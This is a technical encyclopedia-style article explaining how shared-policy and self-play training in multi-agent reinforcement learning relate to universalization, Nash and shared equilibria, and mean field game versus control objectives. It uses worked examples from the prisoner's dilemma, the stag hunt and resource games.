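# Shared-policy and symmetric-strategy objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning

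## Background: games, policies and training one network for many agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may be vehicles in a fleet, units in a video game, or language models that pass work to one another. Engineers often train a single policy and install it in every agent, or train a policy by having it play against copies of itself. Both practices resemble the old moral test of considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way. How far the resemblance goes is a mathematical question, and stating it precisely requires some terms from reinforcement learning and game theory.

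### Policies and returns

A reinforcement learning agent observes something about its environment, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule, possibly randomized, that maps what it observes to what it does. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose parameters fix how likely each action is after each observation. The return *G* adds up the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

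*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Training aims at a policy with a high expected return. Policy-gradient methods get there by small steps. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, the algorithm records the returns, and it then shifts the parameters θ in the direction

E[ *G* · ∇ log π(*a* | *o*) ],

where π(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* after observation *o*, and the gradient ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. In words, actions that preceded high returns become more likely, at the expense of the rest. Suppose a policy pulls one of two levers with equal probability, and the levers pay 2 and 5 on average. Moving one percentage point of probability to the better lever raises the expected return by 0.03. The gradient therefore points that way, and after enough steps the policy pulls the better lever nearly every time.

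The basic difficulty of the multi-agent case is that other learning agents change, unlike the levers in this example. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that each agent can treat the others as part of its environment, but that environment then shifts whenever the others update their policies.

### Games and symmetry

A game is any situation in which what one agent receives depends on what the others do. In a normal-form game, all players choose one action at the same time, and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff. A Markov game takes place over time. At each step the game is in some state, all players act, and each receives its own reward. The state and the joint action together determine the next state, possibly with some randomness. In a shared fishery, for example, the state is the stock of fish, each player's reward is its own catch, and the next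 season's stock depends on how much everyone took. One can also treat the choice of a whole policy as a single move, with the expected return as its payoff, so a small normal-form game can represent a much longer interaction.

Games can be classified by how the players' payoffs are related. In a zero-sum game such as chess, whatever one side gains the other loses. In a common-payoff game, all players always receive the same payoff, as when a team of robots earns one score. Mixed-motive games lie between these two, because the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

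Symmetry is a separate property. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) uses the standard definition, on which permuting the players' actions permutes their payoffs in the same way. For two players this means *r*¹(*a*, *b*) = *r*²(*b*, *a*), so player 1 gets the same payoff for playing *a* against *b* as player 2 would. The paper calls a Markov game symmetric if the condition holds in every state. Players who all choose the same action therefore get the same payoff. The battle of the sexes game fails this requirement. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers opera and the other football. If both go to the opera, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1.

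A symmetric game need not be a common-payoff game, because players who act differently may receive very different payoffs. A common-payoff game can also be asymmetric. For example, a goalkeeper and a striker share the result of a match, but swapping their actions changes it. Symmetric games matter here because, as Bharadwaj and colleagues observe, copies of the same AI system naturally face one another in them.

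In a symmetric game, let *V*(*x*, *y*) be the expected return to an agent that uses policy *x* while all the others use policy *y*. This function is the same for every agent, so it needs no agent index. When all agents use *x*, each has an expected return of *V*(*x*, *x*).

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating alone. If all players use the same policy *x*, they are in Nash equilibrium exactly when

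*V*(*x*, *x*) ≥ *V*(*z*, *x*) for every policy *z*.

Only the first argument changes in this comparison. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy alone, but everyone may still do much worse than if they had all adopted some other policy.

### Three payoff tables

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual illustration. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
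|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection gives a player a higher return whether its partner cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. If a player cooperates with probability *x* and its partner with probability *y*, the player's expected return is *V*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *x* + 4*y* − *xy*. Increasing *x* always lowers this return, while increasing *y* always raises it.

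In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting the stag if the other does too, but risks catching nothing if the other goes after a hare.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | −10, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, −10 | 1, 1 |

Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, because neither hunter gains by switching to hare alone, and it is the best outcome for both. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag alone loses 10. If the partner hunts stag with probability *y*, the expected payoff is 14*y* − 10 for stag and 1 + 2*y* for hare, so stag is the better choice only when *y* exceeds 11/12. In a third equilibrium, both hunt stag with probability exactly 11/12, which makes stag and hare equally good for each.

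In the remaining game, the players' interests don't conflict. The two players score only if they choose different actions, as when two workers face two tasks that each need one worker.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game is symmetric and has a common payoff. Its two best outcomes, in which one agent plays A and the other plays B, are both Nash equilibria. But when two copies of one policy observe the same thing, the best they can do is each choose A or B independently with equal probability, which succeeds half the time.

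### One network for many agents

Parameter sharing means training one network on the experience of all agents and using it as every agent's policy. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993). Tan compared independent learners with agents that shared sensations, past episodes or learned policies, and found that sharing episodes or policies sped up learning but required communication. Gupta and colleagues brought parameter sharing to deep neural networks in 2017, as did Chu and Ye.

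Foerster and colleagues in 2016, and later Gupta's group, added a label to each observation that indicates which agent the network is acting for. Terry and colleagues, who call this agent indication, proved that it allows a single shared policy to represent any collection of separate policies, because the network can read the label and apply whatever policy suits that agent. Agents that share a network may therefore behave in entirely different ways, so anyone who wants to read a moral principle into a shared policy has to check first what the network receives as input.

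The main practical reason to share a network is efficiency. When a hundred agents share one network, all their experience trains the same parameters, and the engineer stores and updates one network instead of a hundred. The best-known measurement of the effect of sharing is in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021). Yu, Velu and colleagues tested a policy-gradient algorithm called MAPPO on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each unit is an agent and the whole team receives one reward. On ten selected maps, they compared MAPPO with shared networks to MAPPO with separate networks for every unit, using six random seeds. The table gives the median win rates on five of those maps.

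| Map | Shared networks | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| corridor | 100.0% | 82.2% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1% | 44.4% |
| MMM2 | 90.6% | 13.0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3% | 11.4% |

Sharing performed better on all ten maps, narrowly on the easy ones and by a very large margin on some of the hard ones. Pooled data probably explains much of this, since the shared network's training batches grow with the number of units. All units had the same reward, and each unit's observation included its identity, so the experiment tests how fast a team learns, not what a shared policy does when the agents' interests conflict.

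Sharing one policy among agents remains a default. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies multi-agent reinforcement learning to macroeconomic models, adopts it as the standard paradigm. *Prism* (2026) describes it as widely adopted but says that a single policy often fails to capture differences between agents. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes it as a predominant approach in systems that combine several language-model agents.

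The advantage of sharing a policy is less clear with language models than in StarCraft. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language-model agents on mathematics and programming problems, with either one policy for all roles or one per role. Every role received the same reward, based on whether the final answer was correct. Separate policies learned faster and usually reached higher peak performance. In a workflow where three copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model propose answers and an aggregator settles on one, separate policies solved 50.9% of the mathematics problems, compared with 46.5% for a shared policy. With a smaller model, the two performed about the same.

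Zeng and colleagues traced the shared policy's slowness to roles with short outputs, such as the aggregator, which contributed far more than an equal share of the gradient. After they reweighted the gradient, the shared policy matched the speed and peak performance of the separate policies. They trained each configuration only once, so small differences are weak evidence. Even the separate policies were small add-ons to one frozen base model, which may be why pooling the data helped so little.

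Self-play, in which a policy trains against current or past copies of itself, is the close relative of parameter sharing in competitive games. Murphy describes how one policy can play both sides in chess if the program swaps the two players' pieces in the input on the opponent's turn. For each side, the other copy is then part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent methods apply. Terry and colleagues point out that parameter sharing with agent indication is equivalent to simple self-play when applied to a competitive game. Self-play reliably reaches a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but Murphy warns that it may cycle without settling in other games.

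### Universalization

To universalize is to judge a choice by what would follow if everyone in the same position made it. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, traces the idea to Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time "will that it should become a universal law". The economist John Roemer turned a version of this into a solution for games. In a symmetric game, a simple Kantian equilibrium is the action that each player would most want all players to take, which in the prisoner's dilemma is cooperation. Istrate notes that the link to Kant's own ethics is loose, and that Roemer recognizes this. People sometimes reason this way. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, told participants about John, one of twenty vacationers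 at a lake, who is considering using a powerful new fishing hook. If more than seven people use it, the fish population collapses, but John knows that nobody else will use it. When the others had no interest in the hook, 76% of participants found it acceptable for John to use it. When the others would all have liked to use it but had decided against it, 44% did, although the actual consequences were the same. Levine and colleagues do not claim that this is the main way people make moral judgments, and in a further experiment only 27% of their participants changed their verdict as the number of interested people varied.

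In the notation above, to universalize is to look for the policy *x* that maximizes *V*(*x*, *x*), the common-policy objective. Parameter sharing and self-play also put one policy in every position, but they don't automatically produce a universalized policy, because training that rewards each copy only for its own payoff can teach all the copies to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player would then get 1 point instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

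## What training a shared policy optimizes

When every agent runs the same policy *x*, a small change to *x* alters the return *V*(*x*, *x*) in two ways, because it changes what the agent does and also what all the others do. By the chain rule, the derivative is a sum:

d/d*x* *V*(*x*, *x*) = ∂₁*V*(*x*, *x*) + ∂₂*V*(*x*, *x*)

Here ∂₁ is the derivative with respect to the first argument, the agent's own policy, and ∂₂ is the derivative with respect to the second, everyone else's policy. For a neural network, both are derivatives with respect to its parameters θ.

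An algorithm that follows the whole sum performs gradient ascent on the common-policy objective, and so universalizes. An algorithm that follows only ∂₁, the own-reward gradient, improves one agent's policy as if the other copies would stay fixed, although the same update changes them too.

The derivative with respect to one variable can differ a good deal from the derivative taken after setting the variables equal. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks*, illustrate this with the function *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*² at *x* = *y* = 1. The derivative is 1 in *x* and 2 in *y*, but setting *y* = *x* before differentiating gives 3.

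### The prisoner's dilemma with one policy

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a policy is just a probability of cooperating. If that probability is *p* for a player and *q* for its partner, the player's expected return, as before, is

*V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 − *p* + 4*q* − *pq*.

If both players are copies of one policy, then *q* = *p*, and the derivatives are

∂₁*V* = −(1 + *p*) and ∂₂*V* = 4 − *p*, which add up to 3 − 2*p*.

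The own-reward gradient is negative for every *p*, so training lowers the probability of cooperation until it reaches zero. The gradient is largest in magnitude when the copies cooperate most, because defecting increases an agent's reward more against a cooperator than against a defector.

The common-policy objective is *V*(*p*, *p*) = 1 + 3*p* − *p*². Its derivative, 3 − 2*p*, is positive from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1, so training on this objective ends in full cooperation, where each copy gets 3 points.

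Own-reward training makes every copy worse off as it proceeds. Suppose the policy cooperates half the time, so each copy averages 2.25 points. If one copy alone cooperated only 40% of the time, it would average 2.4. But the update changes both copies, and when both cooperate 40% of the time, each averages only 2.04. The next update lowers cooperation again for the same reason.

Maximizing *V*(*p*, *p*) can mean defecting some of the time. If a lone defector received 8 points instead of 5, the objective would be 1 + 6*p* − 4*p*², which peaks at *p* = 3/4 with 3.25 points each. The best common policy would then defect a quarter of the time, because the occasional 8 outweighs what the copies lose when both defect. Bharadwaj and colleagues study simple Kantian equilibria in deterministic policies, but for this reason they note that randomized strategies can leave all players better off than the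 best common action.

### Which return multiplies which action

A learning algorithm usually has no formula for *V* and must estimate its gradient from play. Take two agents that run the same network. Let *G*₁ and *G*₂ be their returns in one episode, and let *L*₁ be the sum of ∇ log π(*a* | *o*) over the actions of agent 1, with *L*₂ defined likewise. Moving the parameters along *L*₁ makes the actions of agent 1 more likely. The usual way to pool the experience of both agents is the update

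½ (*G*₁*L*₁ + *G*₂*L*₂),

in which each agent's actions count in proportion to that agent's own return. On average, this equals the own-reward gradient. The alternative is to use the mean return *M* = (*G*₁ + *G*₂)/2 for both:

½ (*M* *L*₁ + *M* *L*₂)

In a symmetric game, the average of this update is half the derivative of *V*(*x*, *x*), so it points along the common-policy gradient. Because one network chose both agents' actions, changing its parameters changes the probability of the episode through both agents' actions. The derivative of agent 1's expected return is therefore the average of *G*₁(*L*₁ + *L*₂). By symmetry, *G*₁ can be replaced by *G*₂, and so by the mean of the two. With *n* agents the factor is 1/*n*, which only affects the step size.

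The two rules give different results in the prisoner's dilemma. At *p* = ½, cooperating contributes +2 to an agent's *L* and defecting contributes −2. A positive update increases cooperation.

| Outcome | Probability | Update with own returns | Update with the mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1/4 | +6 | +6 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 1/2 | −5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1/4 | −2 | −2 |
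| **Average** | | **−1.5** | **+1** |

The difference comes entirely from rounds in which the copies act differently. With own returns, the defector's 5 points favor defection and the cooperator's 0 adds nothing. With the mean return, both actions get 2.5, so their contributions cancel. The averages agree with the formulas at *p* = 0.5, where −(1 + *p*) is −1.5 and half of 3 − 2*p* is 1. Two programs with the same network and the same game could therefore differ in a single variable, and one would learn to defect while the other learned to cooperate.

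### Shared equilibria

*Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest analysis of the usual update. The researchers worked at J.P. Morgan and wanted to simulate markets, so they needed agents that share a network but are not all alike. In their experiments, 5 to 10 merchants buy and sell a good, and each earns its own profit.

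Each agent has a type, λ, which the simulation draws at the start of an episode. A merchant's type consists of the share of each customer group it can reach and its aversion to holding stock. Agents can have different type distributions, and Vadori and colleagues call the parameters of an agent's distribution its supertype, Λ. The shared policy π(*a* | *s*, λ) takes the agent's type and its own state *s* as input, so two merchants using the same network can set different prices. Labeling each agent with its index is the special case in which an agent's type is always its index.

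Such a game is not symmetric, because a well-connected merchant earns more than an isolated one. Vadori and colleagues do require that an agent's reward and the dynamics of the game don't depend on which of the other agents is which. They can then write *V*_Λ(π₁, π₂) for the expected return to an agent of supertype Λ that uses π₁ while all the others use π₂. Averaging over the agents gives

*V̂*(π₁, π₂) = the expected return to an agent picked at random that uses π₁ while all the others use π₂.

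The average makes the game symmetric again, as when two people each submit a chess program and a coin toss decides which program plays white. Both people face the same problem because each needs a program that plays well from either side.

Proposition 1 of the paper shows that, with unlimited data, the pooled update with individual rewards equals the gradient of *V̂*(π₁, π₂) in its first argument only, taken where both arguments are the current policy. This follows because each agent's contribution to the update is the known formula for the derivative of its expected return with respect to its own policy, with the other agents' policies held fixed, and the average of these derivatives is the derivative of the average. Training therefore amounts to setting all agents to the current policy, picking one at random, taking a step that improves its individual reward, and copying the result to every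 agent. Using data from all agents instead of one makes the estimate less noisy but does not change its direction.

If this process settles, it should settle at a policy that cannot be improved in this way. Vadori and colleagues call π\* a shared equilibrium if

*V̂*(π\*, π\*) ≥ *V̂*(π, π\*) for every policy π.

π\* is a best response to copies of itself when the payoff is averaged over the roles an agent may have. It is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy. In an ε-shared equilibrium, another policy may do better, but by no more than ε.

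When the type is the agent's index, the policies compared with π\* include those that change only one agent's behavior, so a shared equilibrium is also an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the original game. When several agents have the same type but different expected returns, π\* only has to be best for them on average. The prisoner's dilemma has one type, and its only shared equilibrium is to defect.

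This is the right target for a market simulation because merchants in a real market compete. Merchants trained on the common-policy objective would lose their reason to undercut one another.

### When training reaches a shared equilibrium

A policy that beats its predecessor may lose to some earlier one, so repeated improvement need not lead anywhere. Vadori and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call extended transitivity. Write *u*(*y*, *x*) for the payoff of playing *y* against *x*. The game is extended transitive if there is a bounded function *T* such that for every ε > 0 there is some δ > 0 with the following property:

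if *u*(*y*, *x*) − *u*(*x*, *x*) > ε, then *T*(*y*) − *T*(*x*) > δ.

They describe *T* as the skill that players learn. If a new policy does clearly better against the current policy than the current policy does against itself, skill must rise by at least some fixed amount. A simple case is a zero-sum game in which every policy has a strength *t* and the payoff is the difference in strength, *t*(*x*) − *t*(*y*).

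Under this condition, their Theorem 1 shows that an ε-shared equilibrium exists for every ε > 0 and that self-play reaches one in finitely many steps, provided each step gains more than ε. Every such step raises *T* by more than δ. Since *T* is bounded, self-play must eventually stop, and it can stop only at a policy that no other policy beats by more than ε. An exact shared equilibrium also exists if the sets of states, actions and types are finite and the rewards are bounded.

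The prisoner's dilemma satisfies the condition. A policy with cooperation probability *y* gains (*x* − *y*)(1 + *x*) over *x* when the partner plays *x*, so *T* can be the probability of defecting, with δ = ε/2. For ε = 0.1, self-play needs fewer than 20 steps. "Skill" in this game is therefore the tendency to defect, and the players' returns fall as it grows. The theorem guarantees that learning reaches a stable policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy earns high returns.

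Rock-paper-scissors violates the condition because *T* would have to rise with each switch from rock to paper, paper to scissors and scissors back to rock, which is impossible. Even where the condition holds, the theorem is weaker for neural networks, because a gradient step tries only nearby policies and usually gains less as training goes on. A run can therefore stop gaining ε per update while a very different policy would still do much better. If a game has several shared equilibria, as the stag hunt does, the theorem doesn't determine which one training will reach.

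### Common payoffs and shared rewards

When all agents always receive the same payoff, each agent's own return is the mean return, so the two update rules are the same. In the game where two workers must choose different tasks, a worker who picks task A with probability *p*, and whose partner picks it with probability *q*, has expected payoff *V*(*p*, *q*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. The own-reward gradient at *q* = *p* is 1 − 2*p*, and the derivative of *V*(*p*, *p*) is 2 − 4*p*, which is twice as large. Both are zero at *p* = ½. Every agent had the same reward in the StarCraft teams of Yu and colleagues and the language-model teams of Zeng and colleagues, so these teams were training on the common-policy objective.

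Agents with individual rewards can be treated the same way by summing their rewards. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) proved that this restores the common-policy gradient in symmetric two-player games. The paper's main method trains an agent against an opponent that approximates a best response to it, in the hope that the agent will learn to make cooperation worthwhile for the opponent. Agents trained only in this way did not cooperate with copies of themselves, so the researchers added a self-play term that multiplies the log-probabilities of both players' actions by one player's return.

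This term estimates the gradient of *V*(*x*, *x*). Their Proposition D.2 shows that this gradient is proportional to the one obtained when each player maximizes the sum of both returns. The proof uses a lemma that the two copies have the same expected return in a symmetric game if the starting state favors neither side. Replacing *G*₁ with *G*₁ + *G*₂ therefore changes the gradient only by a factor of two.

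Summing rewards amounts to universalization only if the agents also share a policy. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that gives a lone defector 8 points, two separate networks trained on the summed reward do best if one always cooperates and the other always defects, for a total of 8 points that all go to the defector. A single policy without labels cannot assign the agents these different roles, so its best result is the 3.25 points each computed above. Bharadwaj and colleagues make the same criticism of cooperative algorithms in general, which may leave some agents with low payoffs to raise the total.

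Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) directly compare the two kinds of training in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each round, one player values a coin at 10 and the other at 1, and neither knows at first who has the higher value. They exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Both players do best over time if all the coins go to whoever values them more, which earns each an average of 50 per round. If both always claim all ten, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 per round.

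Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family by self-play, with eight random seeds. When each copy maximized its own reward, the copies earned exactly 27.5. They sent honest messages but then claimed all the coins. When each maximized the sum of rewards, they earned 49.9. Own-reward training also produced greedy play in the two other games the researchers tried, and in models from the Llama and Gemma families. Since these models start out fairly cooperative, the result suggests that own-reward training can override their cooperative habits.

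The cooperative models did badly against the greedy ones, earning 17.5 per round while their opponents earned 50.6. The common-policy objective contains only *V*(*x*, *x*), so training on it never pairs a policy with a different one.

### Zero-sum games

The common-policy objective gives no learning signal in a symmetric two-player zero-sum game. In such a game *V*(*x*, *y*) = −*V*(*y*, *x*), and setting *y* = *x* gives *V*(*x*, *x*) = 0 for every policy. For example, a perfect chess program and a terrible one do equally well against themselves if each plays both colors equally often. At *y* = *x*, the derivatives ∂₁*V* and ∂₂*V* are equal and opposite, so their sum is zero, which Aghajohari and colleagues derive as a corollary of their result on shared rewards. Self-play in such a game therefore learns only from the own-reward gradient.

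Language models are trained on games this way. In *SPIRAL* (2025), one model plays both sides of two-player zero-sum games. The prompt states the model's role, and the two roles receive opposite rewards. Because *G*₂ = −*G*₁, the pooled update becomes ½*G*₁(*L*₁ − *L*₂), which makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes a refinement, also used in *SPIRAL*, that subtracts each role's average return from the returns for that role, so that the first player gets no credit for any advantage of moving first.

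A small programming choice, scoring the same answer in both roles, can cancel this signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for GRPO, a common training method that compares rewards within a group of sampled answers. The model writes strategies for both players in one answer, and the program scores that answer once as each player. Every reward *r* is therefore paired with a reward −*r*, and the group's mean is exactly zero. The update raises and lowers each answer's probability by equal amounts, so the game contributes nothing to training, whatever answers are sampled. This cancellation does not occur in *SPIRAL*, where the two sides make different moves.

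Martin and Sandholm faced the same problem when training one network to reach a Nash equilibrium. The network takes a description of a player as input and outputs that player's strategy. Differentiating each player's payoff with respect to the shared parameters would not work, because in a two-player zero-sum game the two players' gradients would point in exactly opposite directions. Their shared-parameter simultaneous gradient avoids this by copying the network. At each step, the algorithm picks a player at random, uses the copy for that player and the original for everyone else, and differentiates the player's payoff with respect to the copy's parameters alone.

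This is again the own-reward gradient, extended to games with infinitely many players and players who differ. In tests that included a market where each of infinitely many firms decides how much to produce, the amount players could gain by deviating fell toward zero during training. A programmer can easily switch to the other objective without knowing it, because differentiating through a simulated symmetric game without freezing the other copies optimizes *V*(*x*, *x*).

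Following the own-reward gradient does not guarantee success in a zero-sum game either. Take a rock-paper-scissors policy that plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. Paper is the best reply to it, so the gradient shifts probability from scissors to paper. After two steps of size 1, the policy plays paper 60% of the time, and the best reply becomes scissors. The policy circles the equilibrium, in which all three moves are equally likely, and moves further from it with each such step. In *Competitive Policy Optimization*, Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2020) found that two separate policies diverged in rock-paper-scissors when each followed its own gradient. The policies converged under their proposed update, in which each player accounts for the other's simultaneous change.

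While the policy circles, the average return of its two copies stays at zero, so researchers can't use it to tell whether the policy is improving. They need another measure, such as exploitability, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response and is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Nie and colleagues avoided the cancellation by using exploitability as the reward, scoring each answer by how close its pair of strategies came to equilibrium.

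## Very large populations: social optimum or Nash equilibrium

The larger a population is, the less any one agent affects what the others experience. A driver who switches to a road raises the share of drivers on it by a tenth if there are ten drivers, but by only a millionth if there are a million. Mean field theory, which game theorists borrowed from physics, studies the limit in which this effect vanishes. An agent then needs to know only the population distribution μ, which is the fraction of agents in each state. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* that the method suits populations of similar players and approximates a finite population better as the number of players grows.

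In this limit, changing one agent's policy alone has no effect on μ, but changing the policy that all agents share can alter it substantially.

### Two problems with the same payoffs

Let *J*(*x*, μ) be the expected return to an agent that uses policy *x* in a population with distribution μ, and let μ(*y*) be the long-run distribution if everyone uses *y*. The function *V*(*x*, *y*) from the earlier sections is then *J*(*x*, μ(*y*)).

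A mean field game asks for a policy *x* and a distribution μ that satisfy two conditions:

- *J*(*x*, μ) ≥ *J*(*z*, μ) for every policy *z*, so that *x* is a best response to the population as it stands;
- μ = μ(*x*), so that the population is the one that *x* produces.

Together they define a Nash equilibrium. In mean field control, the goal is instead to find the policy that maximizes *J*(*x*, μ(*x*)), which is the common-policy objective *V*(*x*, *x*). Whoever chooses the policy knows that the whole population will follow it, and the solution is a social optimum.

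Suppose that using a resource pays 1 − *x* when a fraction *x* of agents use it, and staying out pays 0. A policy is a probability of using the resource. In a very large population, chance variation averages out, so if everyone uses it with probability *y*, a fraction *y* of agents do. An agent that uses it with probability *x* then expects

*V*(*x*, *y*) = *x*(1 − *y*).

As long as *y* is below 1, using the resource pays more than staying out. The only policy that is a best response to itself is therefore *x* = 1, where everyone uses the resource and gets 0. The best common policy maximizes the average payoff *x*(1 − *x*), which reaches 1/4 at *x* = 1/2. Following the own-reward gradient, 1 − *x*, increases use until it reaches 1, while following the gradient of the common-policy objective, 1 − 2*x*, leads to *x* = 1/2.

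Neither solution changes in a small population, although the payoffs are a little lower. With ten agents, the best common policy earns each agent 0.225, because the number of users varies by chance around five.

Carmona and colleagues also study how to change the players' costs so that self-interested players behave as they would at the social optimum. In the resource game, a toll of 1/2 does this. When half the agents use the resource, using it yields 1/2 before the toll and 0 after it, so nobody gains by switching. Sharing the toll revenue equally gives each agent 1/4.

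Economists measure the gap between the two solutions by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the expected cost at the Nash equilibrium to the expected cost at the social optimum. It is never below 1, and it equals 1 in a model of electric vehicle charging that Carmona and colleagues cite.

### One algorithm with two learning rates

*Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems* (Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière, 2021) proposes a single learning algorithm for both problems. The algorithm builds on Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and action *a*. As is usual in this field, it minimizes costs instead of maximizing returns, so each entry estimates the total discounted cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards.

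The program simulates only one agent, which cannot observe the population. Since all agents are alike, the states that this agent visits can serve as a sample of where the others are. Each step goes as follows:

1. The program moves its estimate of μ toward the agent's current state *s*, by a fraction ρ_μ of the distance.
2. The agent takes the action with the lowest *Q*(*s*, *a*), or occasionally a random one.
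3. The environment returns a cost *f*(*s*, *a*, μ), which depends on the estimated population, and a new state *s*′.
4. The program moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) toward *f* + γ min *Q*(*s*′, ·), the cost just paid plus the discounted cost of continuing from *s*′, by a fraction ρ_Q.

Angiuli and colleagues argued that the ratio of the two learning rates determines which problem the algorithm solves. If ρ_μ is much smaller than ρ_Q, the population barely changes while the table adjusts, so the table settles on the best response to a fixed μ. Then μ drifts toward the distribution this response produces, and the table adjusts again. When both stop changing, they satisfy the two conditions of the mean field game.

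If ρ_μ is much larger, the population estimate adjusts to each change in the table before the next one occurs. The agent therefore always faces a population that already follows its current policy, as in mean field control.

They tested the idea on a problem with known solutions. Agents move along a line, and each is penalized for moving fast and for being far from position 0.6. Another term draws each agent toward 1.5 times the population's mean position *m*, and every agent also receives a penalty of 5*m*². No agent can change *m* alone, so in the Nash equilibrium agents ignore the 5*m*² penalty and gather around 0.8. At the social optimum the mean is about 0.05.

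Both learning rates shrank over 80,000 training episodes, but at different speeds. By the end, a new observation moved the population estimate by less than 0.01% in the game setting and by about 18% in the control setting. The learned policies came close to the Nash equilibrium in the game setting and to the social optimum in the control setting, although the control runs were noisier.

### Why control needs more than one distribution

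The argument for the control case has a gap. The process settles only when both updates average zero. Then the table holds the best response to μ, and μ is the distribution that this response produces. These are the conditions for a Nash equilibrium, and neither depends on the learning rates. The ratio of the rates may influence which of several equilibria the process reaches, but it can't make the process settle at a social optimum that is not an equilibrium.

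The resource game is a simple example of the problem. If the program estimates that a fraction μ of agents use the resource, it assigns a value of 1 − μ to using it and 0 to staying out. The estimated value of using it is therefore never lower than that of staying out, however quickly the estimate of μ changes. The program estimates how crowded the resource is under the current policy, but finding the optimum requires estimating how crowded it would be if everyone chose differently.

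Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2024) made the correction in *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control*. While proving convergence, they found that the control case needs a separate population distribution for each state-action pair. The distribution for (*s*, *a*) is the one that would result if everyone took action *a* in state *s* and followed the current policy in all other states. The algorithm estimates it by simulating a separate path for each pair, and uses it to update *Q*(*s*, *a*).

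Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, stay and move. An action has the opposite effect 1% of the time. At each step, every agent incurs a cost of 5 times the fraction of the population in state 0, plus 1 if the agent itself is in state 1. The discount factor is 0.5. Each agent prefers to be in state 0, but a crowd there raises everyone's cost. The table gives the total discounted cost of each action under the two solutions.

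| State | Nash: stay | Nash: move | Optimum: stay | Optimum: move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.91 | 10.40 | 3.05 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 11.40 | 10.91 | 2.09 | 4.05 |

At the Nash equilibrium, agents stay in state 0 and leave state 1, so 99% of them are in state 0. At the optimum, they do the reverse. The price of anarchy is about 4.8 if agents start from each solution's long-run distribution.

With a single distribution, the crowding charge is the same for both actions in both states, so it raises all four entries equally and can't affect which action looks better. Separate distributions remove this difficulty. Suppose the current policy is optimal, and consider staying in state 0. If everyone did that, and also stayed in state 1 as the policy prescribes, the population would split evenly between the states, so the immediate charge for staying is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The immediate charge for moving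 is only 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, because nearly everyone would be in state 1. This difference makes staying the worse choice, at 3.05 against 1.09 for moving. In simulations, the corrected algorithm learned all four values to within 0.01.

The proof for control assumes that the best policy is unique and deterministic. It therefore doesn't cover the resource game, where a deterministic policy sends either everyone or no one to the resource, and the payoff is 0 in both cases.

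The 2021 experiments approached the social optimum with only one distribution, likely because the population estimate moved so fast that the agent's own latest state made up a large part of it. When the agent moved away from zero, the estimated mean moved too, and the agent was penalized for the shift as if the population had followed. A high learning rate would then partly imitate the missing distributions, because the simulated agent is no longer negligible in its own estimate of the population.

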